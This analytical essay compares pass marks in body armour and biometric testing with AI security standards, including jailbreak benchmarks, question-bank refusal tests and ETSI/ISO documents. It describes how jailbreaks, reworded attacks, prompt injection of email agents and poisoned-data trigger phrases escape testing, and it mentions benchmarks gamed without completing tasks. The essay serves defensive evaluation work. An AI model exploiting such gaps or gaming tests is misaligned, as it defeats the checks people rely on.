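1. The manufacturer submits 62 panels in two sizes.
2. The laboratory soaks 20 of them in water, tumbles 18 in a machine that simulates wear, and keeps 24 at room conditions.
3. A technician checks the consistency of a block of modelling clay by dropping a metal weight on it, then mounts a panel on the block.
4. In the main test, the technician fires seven shots at the panel. If it has seams or similar features, the technician aims three of the shots at what look like its weak points.
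5. After each of the first three shots, the technician removes the panel and measures the dent in the clay.
6. In a separate test on other panels, the technician varies the speed of the bullets to find out how fast they must go to get through.

A model fails if a single bullet goes through a panel. On the soaked panels, dents may be no deeper than 44 mm, or up to 50 mm if the average plus an allowance for variation stays within 44 mm. The chance of penetration at the standard speed, estimated from the varied-speed test, must be below 5 per cent. That test takes the vest past the point of failure, so the laboratory learns how much margin the vest has.

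The Institute added the seventh shot in this version, at 45 degrees near the top edge of the vest. It did so because, in experiments with a gelatin torso, some bullets that struck that edge at a steep angle had glanced off a middle layer into the neck. About 37 per cent of the models that manufacturers submit for certification fail.

### The evidence for 44 millimetres

The dent matters because the blow can kill the wearer even when the vest stops the bullet. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) traces the limit to 1973, when the Department of Justice asked US Army researchers for a light, inconspicuous vest. The risk of death from the blow had to be below 10 per cent, assuming the wearer got medical help within an hour.

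Researchers put seven layers of Kevlar on anaesthetised goats and shot them with .38-calibre bullets. No goat died from the blow. The same bullets made dents averaging 44 mm deep in gelatin blocks behind the same armour, and the researchers adopted that depth as the limit. In other experiments, in which a blunt weight struck unarmoured goats, a 44 mm dent in the chest corresponded to a risk of death of about 10 per cent. The researchers later replaced gelatin with modelling clay because gelatin springs back, so they had to film the dent with a high-speed camera. Clay keeps its shape and is cheap enough for police forces to run the test themselves.

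The evidence linking the 44 mm limit to injury is weak in several places. Clay is softer than a goat's body, so a 44 mm dent in clay corresponds to about 34 mm in the animal, which makes the limit stricter than the goat data justify. Russell Prather, who led the main study in 1977, wrote at the time that the data were too limited for solid conclusions. He later told the National Research Council that his team had wanted a quick starting point for testing soft armour and had never meant to set a lasting standard for armies and police forces. *A Novel Paradigm to Develop Regional Thoracoabdominal Criteria* reanalysed 74 goat tests and found almost the same depth, 44.7 mm, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17.6 to 55.4 mm.

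The limit has no medical validation for hard plates. When researchers fired rifle bullets at plates mounted on human cadavers, faster bullets generally did more damage, but the dents in clay behind the same plates hardly changed with speed.

The Council concluded that the limit had produced armour that was successful but "almost certainly heavier than necessary". Lighter materials bend further inward, so an inaccurate limit either makes soldiers carry unnecessary weight or leaves them less protected. In Air Force Times' *Army's blunt trauma tests on pigs, cadavers may aid body armor designs* (2024), Army researcher McEntire also described the industry's 44 mm standard as hardly precise.

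The Council nevertheless advised the Army to keep the limit until it had something better. The test is cheap, and decades of results make new vests comparable with old ones. The Army also knew of no soldier who had died because a bullet penetrated armour designed to stop it, but the dent limit concerns bullets that do not penetrate. *Behind armor blunt trauma* provides more relevant evidence, because it recreated 47 real shootings on clay. Where the wearer had suffered little more than bruises, the dents averaged 29.2 mm, with a spread of about 12 mm either way. Some of the shootings that caused only minor injuries therefore probably produced dents close to the limit or beyond it. The 44 mm limit has a real connection to injury and seems cautious, though I would not call it well measured.

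### Vests that passed and then failed

Zylon is a synthetic fibre stronger than Kevlar. Manufacturers began using it around 2000 to make thinner, lighter vests, which passed the standard of the time. In June 2003, in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, a bullet went through a police officer's Zylon vest that should have stopped it, and seriously wounded him. The National Institute of Justice collected used Zylon vests from police forces and shot at 103 of them, and bullets penetrated 60.

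Moisture and heat had weakened the fibre. The pass mark was sound for the new vests that the laboratories had tested, but police officers wear a vest for years, often in hot weather. Firing more shots at new vests would not have revealed the problem.

The Institute issued interim requirements in August 2005. A full revision replaced them in 2008, according to NIST's catalogue entry *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor*. The magazine American Cop attributes the changes largely to Zylon. The National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2008) introduced the tumbling machine, in which soft panels spent ten days at 65°C and 80 per cent humidity before ballistic testing. Tumbling exposes materials that deteriorate quickly, but it does not correspond to any fixed number of years in service.

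The 2023 version keeps the tumbling. Bullets must not penetrate the tumbled panels either, but the laboratory records the depth of the dents without applying a limit. The National Institute of Justice's *Find compliant armor* page has the first list of models that meet this version and three addenda that revise it.

### False matches

A fingerprint or face reader is more like an AI system than a vest is, because its core is usually a learned model. The model scores how similar a new image is to the one the owner enrolled, and the reader accepts the person if the score is above a threshold.

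A biometric reader's false match rate is the probability that it accepts somebody else's finger or face, and its false non-match rate is the probability that it rejects the owner's. Raising the match threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. A limit on false matches therefore means little without a limit on false non-matches, since a reader that rejects everybody has no false matches. AI safeguards need both kinds of limit for the same reason.

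NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US government agencies follow when people log in to their services, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, up from the earlier requirement of 1 in 1,000. They also recommend a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the stricter limit on false matches to better technology and a wish to match other standards, such as that of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login. NIST therefore tightened the limit because products had improved, not because anyone had found that 1 in 1,000 was causing harm.

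The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set out four levels for readers in phones and similar devices:

| Level | People in the accuracy test | Strangers accepted | Owners rejected | Fakes accepted, for each kind of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

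All the percentages are upper limits. At the two levels with 25 people, the manufacturer must also document its own test supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 for strangers, because 25 people are far too few to demonstrate that rate.

### Why a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials

The rule of three, which FAR.AI used for the models it could not break, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a reader wrongly accepts a stranger with probability *p*, and a laboratory runs *n* independent trials. The chance that it sees no error at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

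(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

The FIDO Alliance compares each of 245 people with every other, which makes 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. The pairs are not independent because each person appears in 244 of them, so one person whose face resembles many others can cause a cluster of errors. When errors occur, the laboratory accounts for this by drawing 245 people at random from the original group, with repeats, and recalculating the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times to see how much the rate varies. If the test produced no errors, every resample would also show none, so FIDO instead uses the rule of three and treats the pairs as independent, which somewhat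 overstates the evidence.

FIDO also accepts 80 per cent confidence in place of 95, which lowers the constant from 3 to 1.61. A reader whose true error rate is exactly at the limit then has a one in five chance of passing, instead of one in twenty. In FIDO's simulation of a test with 298,900 comparisons, a reader could make 23 errors and still pass at 80 per cent confidence, compared with 17 at 95 per cent.

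NIST's limit applies to each demographic group separately, so a biometric reader that too often confuses members of one group with one another fails even if its average is good. Meeting the limit for every group is much harder to show than meeting it on average. If a third of FIDO's 245 people belong to one group, they form only about 3,300 pairs, and even a perfect result supports a claim of no better than about 1 in 1,100 for that group. A laboratory would need about 245 people from each group.

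### When the attacker chooses the input

The *p* in the derivation is an average over inputs like those in the test. If one forbidden request in a billion is worded so that an AI model always answers it, a tester who draws 30,000 requests at random has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of drawing one. The tester will almost certainly report no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But an attacker doesn't draw requests at random, and one who finds the wording, by searching or by luck, can use it every time.

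More trials of the same kind don't solve this, because even three billion requests without a failure would provide no evidence about a kind of input that the tester never samples.

FIDO's accuracy test for biometrics measures how often a system accepts strangers who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone else. FIDO notes that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. NIST cites the same limitation to explain why it allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as a phone or security key, which the attacker would also have to steal.

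Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes two approaches to testing. Biometrics testers analyse large evaluations statistically, while IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?" Testers of AI systems need both approaches, because statistics can estimate how often an ordinary or repeated attack works, but a single success by a determined attacker may matter most.

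### Testing fakes one kind at a time

Biometrics laboratories test deliberate attacks separately, using fakes such as a gelatin fingerprint or a mask. They measure the result with the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines as the share of attempts with one kind of fake that the reader accepts as the real person. Two fakes are of the same kind if the laboratory made them the same way and they differ only in the person they copy, so fakes made from two different gelatin recipes count as two kinds.

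A FIDO laboratory chooses 14 kinds of fake, six from an easier level and eight from a harder one. Four of the harder kinds must suit the reader's particular technology, so the test is partly adaptive. The laboratory makes each kind for 15 people, 210 fakes in all, and tries each fake ten times. At the stricter limit of 7 per cent, the reader may accept at most ten of the 150 attempts with each kind.

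Requiring a reader to meet the limit for each kind of fake separately makes a large difference. A reader that accepted every fake made with one gelatin recipe and rejected the other 13 kinds would have an average acceptance rate of 7.1 per cent. It would fail FIDO's looser limit of 15 per cent for each kind, but would pass if the limit applied to the average, even though anyone with the recipe could get in. For face readers that check people's identity remotely, FIDO limits the rate to 7 per cent for each kind of fake and 4 per cent over all of them.

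The reason for choosing 7 per cent is less clear. In early 2018, FIDO's draft allowed up to 20 per cent of attempts to succeed with most kinds of fake and up to 50 per cent with the rest. FIDO tightened the limit to 7 per cent in 2020 and added a level at 15 per cent in 2021. NIST seems to have tightened its limit too. Its guidelines now recommend a rate below 7 per cent, but a comment from FaceTec, a maker of face recognition software, quotes a draft that set the limit at 15 per cent. FaceTec wanted a limit of zero, but no laboratory could confirm that rate, since by the rule of three even 150 failed attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to 2 per cent.

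None of these changes came with a study of how different rates affect people. A reader can also pass with a true rate above the limit, because FIDO compares the laboratory's count directly with the 7 per cent, without a confidence interval. One that accepted ten fakes out of 150 could easily have a true rate of 11 per cent. Attackers can also try more than once, since NIST allows ten failed attempts in a row on a reader with fake detection before it must impose a delay. If each attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance, at least one of the ten would succeed about half the time. The limit is tolerable mainly because the attacker also needs the victim's device.

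The test also covers only the kinds of fake that the laboratory makes. FIDO added deepfake videos to its list in 2023. An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding a false image straight into the software. FIDO asks makers of remote face readers to document their protection against such injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents but does not attack the product. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, an international standard for testing such protection is still in development and is likely to weight attacks by complexity.

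### How good an AI system has to be

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls, ask how good an AI system has to be in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They regard the answer as social and political, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. People also judge equal harms differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

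If they are right, engineers can't determine the pass mark for an AI system by doing more testing. A laboratory can measure that an agent obeys one malicious email in a thousand, but it has no special authority to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Neither do companies when other people bear the harm.

To specify the attacker, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the nuclear industry's practice of fixing a "design basis", the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that could crash into the reactor building. A "design basis threat" is the equivalent for deliberate attacks. Engineers then know what they have to design for, and everyone can see what the design basis leaves out. They accept that it may be hard to list enough of the threats to AI, since these vary in so many ways.

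Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be that it is safe. Aviation engineers may aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead reach that confidence by understanding how the system works and checking it against a specification. Nobody understands a large AI model in that way, so testers treat it as a closed box and rely on methods such as red teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby believe give very low confidence.

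The proposed remedy is to put a simple, thoroughly checked guard around the model. It suits cases where checking a result is easier than producing it. That makes it promising for agents, because a short program can reliably stop an agent from sending files to an address that isn't on an approved list. I think it is much less promising for jailbreaks. Deciding whether an explanation of chemistry would help a poisoner is not simple, so the guard would probably have to be another learned model with the same weaknesses.

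### What a defensible pass mark needs

A pass mark is easiest to defend when someone can trace it to a harm. A company with 10,000 email agents, each of which receives ten malicious emails a year, faces 100,000 attacks a year. If it can tolerate one successful hijacking a year, no more than 1 in 100,000 attacks may succeed, and a tester would need about 300,000 failed attacks to show that. At the 0.1 per cent attack success rate that Claude Fable 5.1 achieved on Gray Swan's benchmark, the company could expect about 100 hijackings a year. Companies could estimate the inputs to this calculation from their own records of attacks and losses.

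The calculation is much harder for biological weapons, because nobody can run the equivalent of the goat experiments. The closest equivalent is studies of how much AI adds to what people can do, but these don't measure how many people would be hurt. AI security therefore has no pass mark supported by even as much evidence as the 44 mm limit. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard instead bases its pass mark on competing products, much as NIST did with false matches.

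The standard also has to set limits on the attacker. This is easier for body armour because, with a given type of bullet, faster shots are generally harder to stop. If a vest stops a shot faster than the rules require, the laboratory can therefore count the result. Attacks on AI systems have no such order. A model that resists a week of automated search may still fall to a simple rewording. A committee would have to define several attackers, each with limits on time, money and attempts, and set a pass mark for each, as FIDO does for each kind of fake biometric. RAND's security levels cover the first step, defining the attackers, for the theft of model weights. Tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection have lists of techniques but no agreed attackers.

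AI testers' biggest advantage is the number of trials they can run. FIDO has to recruit 245 people and make 210 fakes, while a program can send 30,000 requests to a model in an afternoon. But 30,000 variations on one idea provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials, just as 29,890 pairs of faces come from only 245 people. A standard should therefore specify how many distinct scenarios and methods of attack a test needs, and require testers to resample those when they calculate the uncertainty.

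Finally, someone has to revise the pass mark when products that met it fail. The body armour standard took five years to reflect what was learned from the failure of Zylon, and FIDO has changed its limits and the fakes used in its tests several times. AI testers update their attacks much faster, but they have few pass marks to revise and no reliable way to learn of failures. The National Institute of Justice learned of the Forest Hills shooting because a police officer was in hospital with a bullet wound. A person who gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has good reason not to report it, and the company may never notice.

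## What published AI security standards require

Standards bodies and governments have published a great deal about AI security, but few of their documents contain a test that a product can fail. In *Review of EU and international standards*, written for a European research project on AI in safety-critical devices, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) listed 886 published and draft standards from five technical committees. They screened the titles and scopes for topics such as robustness, cybersecurity and testing of AI, which left 28 published standards and 19 drafts. The two they studied closely, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, cover how to assess the robustness of neural networks.

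Readers can judge how close a document comes to a security test standard by checking whether it specifies an attacker, a test method, a metric and a pass mark.

### The main documents

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system conforms, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI also has a 32-page technical report on testing, TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024).

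The international bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish several AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats to those systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). The ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, is partly finished. Part 2, an overview, came out in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, is a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026), and part 7, on red teaming, is at a much earlier stage.

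In the United States, NIST announced in August 2025 that it would write "control overlays" for AI, which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to uses such as chatbots and agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, encourages standards and research but sets no product requirements. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software flaws, has drafted an AI Security Verification Standard.

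China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, grades AI systems under the name AILuminate. The table compares these documents with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard and leaves out those that are too unfinished to judge:

| Document | Attacker | Test method | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Types of attack only | No | No | No |
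| ETSI TR 104 066 | No | Guidance | Guidance on how complete a test is | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Types of attack only | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | No | General software testing methods | None for security | No |
| NIST control overlays | No | Check that controls are in place | No | No |
| OWASP, 2025 draft | No | Checklist | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer |
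| GB/T 45654-2025 | No | Yes | Share of answers that are acceptable, or refused | Yes |
| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | Known techniques only | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | Grades, mostly relative to a reference system |
| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Known techniques only | Yes | Universal jailbreaks found | No "readily discoverable" jailbreak |

None of these documents specifies how much time, money or skill the attacker has. The SL5 draft does so for the theft of model weights, but it lets the company set most of the new pass marks.

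### What a company must do under EN 304 223

ETSI uses "shall" for mandatory provisions and "should" for recommendations. An assessor can easily check some of the mandatory provisions. For example, developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can detect if a component has been replaced.

The provisions on testing are much looser. Developers must test every system "as part of a security assessment process" before releasing it, and operators must test before deployment. The other four provisions under the testing principle, including the one on using independent testers, are only recommendations. ETSI does not specify which attacks to try, how long to try them, or what result should stop a release.

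Suppose two companies sell email agents. One spends an afternoon running a fixed list of prompt injections against its agent, and the other pays skilled testers to attack its agent for two months. Both have tested their product as part of a security assessment. If the first company's agent obeys one in five malicious emails, the company must manage that risk, but operators choose controls based partly on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance".

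One provision looks like an outcome requirement, because it says developers and operators must ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Read literally, it would probably disqualify every chatbot on the market, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. ETSI is very unlikely to have intended that, because it also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after companies apply controls. Read loosely, the provision is met by any reasonable effort. To apply a reading between these two, an assessor would need to know which attacker a system must withstand and what counts as a pass.

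TS 104 216 could supply them, but EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, so a company can conform to EN 304 223 without using it.

### Guidance and management systems

ISO/IEC 27090 is also guidance. According to ISO's abstract, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it explains how attackers can exploit vulnerabilities, what the consequences can be and which measures help. That will be useful to an engineer unfamiliar with data poisoning, but it sets no requirements that a laboratory could certify a system against.

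ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, does lead to certificates, but they cover the organisation. A company sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls and records its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, suggest connecting this process to a measurement by having the company define, before release, the largest acceptable drop in a system's safety score under attack. One company could set the limit at 5 percentage points and another at 30. An auditor could confirm that each had kept to its own limit, and both could hold the same certificate.

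OWASP's draft works similarly at the product level. It lists statements to verify, grouped into three levels of rigour. Under the 2025 version, the person checking verifies that each model release goes through a suite of jailbreak tests and that an evaluator flags any rise in harmful answers beyond a threshold the developer sets. This catches a release that is worse than the previous one, but a developer whose first release was very weak could keep passing.

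The ETSI report on testing addresses a gap in FAR.AI's document, which does not specify how much testing is enough. The report's summary in KIOS CoE's *Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from a Cypriot research centre, refers to "test adequacy criteria", which measure a test's progress and can determine when to stop. In ordinary software testing, a common criterion is the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. Most of a trained model's behaviour is not written as lines of code, so a good criterion is harder to find. Because the ETSI document is a technical report, it can only describe the options, and a standard would still have to choose one.

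AI testers need a common procedure most for red teaming, but work on one is slow. ISO/IEC registered part 7 of the 42119 series, which would cover red teaming, as a project in April 2025. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's list of work, still listed it as a project in August 2026. Part 7 is planned to give "technology-agnostic guidance" on choosing objectives and attack vectors and on planning and carrying out an assessment. Guidance meant for every kind of AI is unlikely to specify how many hours a tester should spend on an email agent.

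Part 8 might come closer. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* describes it as a proposal for standardised benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI. ISO/IEC lists a working-group draft, which covers systems that take and return text and explains how to interpret the results. However, part 8 builds on part 7, which is also unfinished.

### China's question banks

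The Chinese documents are the clearest example of pass marks set by a public authority. TC260-003, a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, came out in February 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept its main figures. The new standard is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the safety assessments that regulators expect before a public launch.

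A provider has to build three banks of questions and test its service on random samples from them:

| Questions | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of generated content | 2,000, covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500, covering 17 of the risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
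| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A provider must also reject a training data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. Automated checks cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent of the data checked must pass.

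The two limits on refusals apply together, like those for a biometric reader, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing everything. Most Western tests of safeguards do not set both limits.

However, the numbers largely measure content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of what the standard calls core socialist values, such as inciting subversion of state power, and nine concern discrimination. The refusal test covers these 17 risks. The others include infringements of privacy or copyright, unfair commercial practices, and answers too inaccurate for their purpose. A service can fail because it gives a political answer to an ordinary question, even if no attacker is involved.

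The figures also do not set a level of resistance to jailbreaks. Passing the refusal test shows how a service responds to questions from the provider's own question bank. The provider may have trained the service on very similar questions, and a user who rewords one may get a different answer. Even without rewording, the limit is lenient by security standards. If a service answered each forbidden question with an independent probability of 5 per cent, a user who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

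The sample is also too small to show reliably whether a service meets the limit. A service that answers 15 of 300 forbidden questions just passes, but its true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. FIDO's biometric tests have the same weakness. A committee could still adapt the Chinese design to test security by replacing the question bank with attacks from a specified attacker and keeping the limit on unnecessary refusals.

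### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons began with a test of ordinary harmful requests. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced version 1.0 as an industry-standard benchmark of AI products' risk and reliability. Goel and colleagues at MLCommons then added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which works as follows for text:

1. The system answers 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories, such as weapons, hate and privacy.
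2. An AI judge labels each answer as violating or non-violating, which gives a baseline score.
3. Software rewrites every request using each of a set of publicly known jailbreak techniques.
4. The system answers the rewritten requests, and the same judge labels the answers.
5. The difference between the two shares of non-violating answers is the "Resilience Gap".

Grades depend mainly on a comparison with a reference system, an open-weight model that performs well and is small enough to run easily. If S is the tested system's share of violating answers and S_ref is the reference system's share, the grade depends on the ratio S/S_ref. The right-hand column shows what the bands would mean if the reference gave violating answers 20 per cent of the time:

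| Grade | Rule | Violating answers if S_ref = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio at most 0.5 | Up to 10% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 10% to 30% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to below 3 | 30% to 60% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 60% or more |

"Good" therefore means competitive with current products. In this example, a system could give violating answers to more than a quarter of harmful requests and still be graded "Good". Only the top grade has an absolute limit. The reference must also stay fixed, because a better one would lower the grades of unchanged systems.

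Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text systems, which they did not name. On average, 79.9 per cent of answers to the plain requests were non-violating, compared with 60.1 per cent under attack. Grades fell for 35 of the 39 systems, by one level for 29 and by two for six. No system earned a jailbreak grade above Good. Three of five systems that also accept images dropped a grade.

The gap alone would be a poor pass mark, because a system that answered every harmful request without a jailbreak would have a gap of zero. In the tests, scores dropped least for sexual content, by 6.4 points, partly because the systems had already done worst there on plain requests. MLCommons avoids this problem by reporting both scores along with the gap.

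The judge's errors are more troubling. On 921 answers with known labels, it missed 17.1 per cent of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of the others. Correcting for these errors lowers the average share of violating answers under attack from 39.9 per cent to about 19 per cent. The judge must raise fewer false alarms on plain requests, because it flagged only 20.1 per cent of those answers in total. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on jailbreak attempts, rather than from the systems giving more harmful answers.

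Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is not accurate enough for a final version, but argue that its signal is stable and that the broad grades compensate for noise. This argument holds if the judge makes similar errors for every system, which is doubtful because judges in other studies have treated some models very differently from others.

The score also averages over techniques, so adding weak ones would raise a system's grade. A separate limit for each technique, like FIDO's for each kind of fake, would prevent this. All but one technique cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, but their average effects varied widely, and the least effective had almost none. Goel and colleagues state that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

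The final version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark was due in early 2026, but in June MLCommons still described it as a draft. The limitations listed in its FAQ include testing only in English and only with single exchanges, and error rates too high for important decisions. The grades are not yet a sound basis for choosing a product, but the procedure is specific enough for others to find and correct its faults.

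### "Appropriate" cybersecurity in European law

Some products will have to meet a legal security requirement before anyone has agreed on how to test for it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned data or components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

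The article lists types of attack but doesn't specify an attacker, test method or pass mark. It makes sense to keep numbers out of the law itself, because the same article covers software that ranks CVs and software that controls part of a power grid, and a single limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But the Act also requires a provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system, and it doesn't specify a unit for that level.

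The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline and are still drafting several, including the one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282.

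Without a harmonised standard, each company would have to decide what "appropriate" meant and defend its answer to a regulator. The Commission cited the late standards as a main reason for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. Slow preparations by national authorities also contributed, and companies had lobbied for a delay. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. It moved the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. AI in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028.

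EN 304 223 could not have filled the gap, although it is a European standard and came out before the original deadline. The Commission had not asked ETSI to write the standards for the Act. ETSI's provisions also leave a company to decide how much resistance is enough, which the word "appropriate" does not specify either.

The delay gives CEN and CENELEC time to specify tests but doesn't require them to. If prEN 18282 is another list of processes, companies that follow it will have a legal presumption of conformity, but regulators will still have no measured level of security to compare with the risk.

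### An audit of three frameworks

Companies also rely on documents written for other purposes to guide their security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) audited three of them line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers looked for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could compromise security if a company followed them as written. Four industry experts reviewed the findings.

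The researchers identified 136 concerns. By their count, NIST's framework left 69 per cent of the risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80 per cent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. Common causes were processes without enough detail and instructions too vague to carry out consistently. Agreement among the researchers scored between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Trained readers found the same gaps in the text, but their agreement isn't evidence that the gaps lead to successful attacks, because nobody attacked systems whose developers had followed the frameworks. The team rated each problem's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then combined the two into a risk score. Calculations based on such scores look more precise than they are. If the score is likelihood times severity, as is usual, an unlikely event that destroys a whole system scores 4,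 while a constant but negligible nuisance scores 5.

Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the British toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect people's rights or promote trustworthy AI, not to set strict security controls. The lack of a defence against model theft is therefore more a fault in how companies use these documents than in the documents themselves. The audit also ended in May 2024, before ETSI or ISO had published their AI security standards, so its count of 136 is weak evidence about those standards. Many of the objections to vague instructions do, however, apply to EN 304 223 as well.

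### Process or outcome

The shortage of outcome requirements is partly deliberate. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's summary of its own paper, argues that benchmarks cannot measure an AI system's security. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when people focused on one type of flaw and on trying to break finished programs. Over the next decades, software engineers moved on to analysing code and designs, and then to assessing how a company builds its products. The institute expects a similar change to work for AI. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) brought the argument to a wider audience.

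Its model for assessing a company is BSIMM, the Building Security In Maturity Model. BSIMM assessors observe which security activities software companies carry out, and a company can compare its own with those of others. Synopsys reports, for example, that protecting code integrity became about 20 per cent more common between the 14th and 15th editions. BSIMM does not measure how long the resulting software resists an attacker.

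Proponents of assessing process have two good arguments. First, published tests lose their value because developers can train on the questions or exploit faults in the scoring. BIML cites researchers at Berkeley who obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing any tasks. Second, security depends on the whole system, so a score for the model may not apply to the product.

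The third argument is that testers cannot find some attacks. An attacker who poisons the training data may make the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly miss it. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording the address and date of each item. When somebody reports a poisoned website, the developer can use this record, which no product test could replace, to check whether the model was trained on it.

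One argument for outcome requirements is that process assessments can miss large differences in security. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models differed more than a hundredfold among four companies. All four test their models before release, so ETSI's mandatory provision on testing would probably not distinguish between them. An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can switch to the weakest competitor's model, and a buyer who has only process certificates can't tell which model that is.

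Timm and colleagues also argue that setting a minimum is much easier than deciding how much security is enough. By Herley's asymmetry, a product that fails a test of that minimum is insecure, but a company that lacks a required process may still have a secure product.

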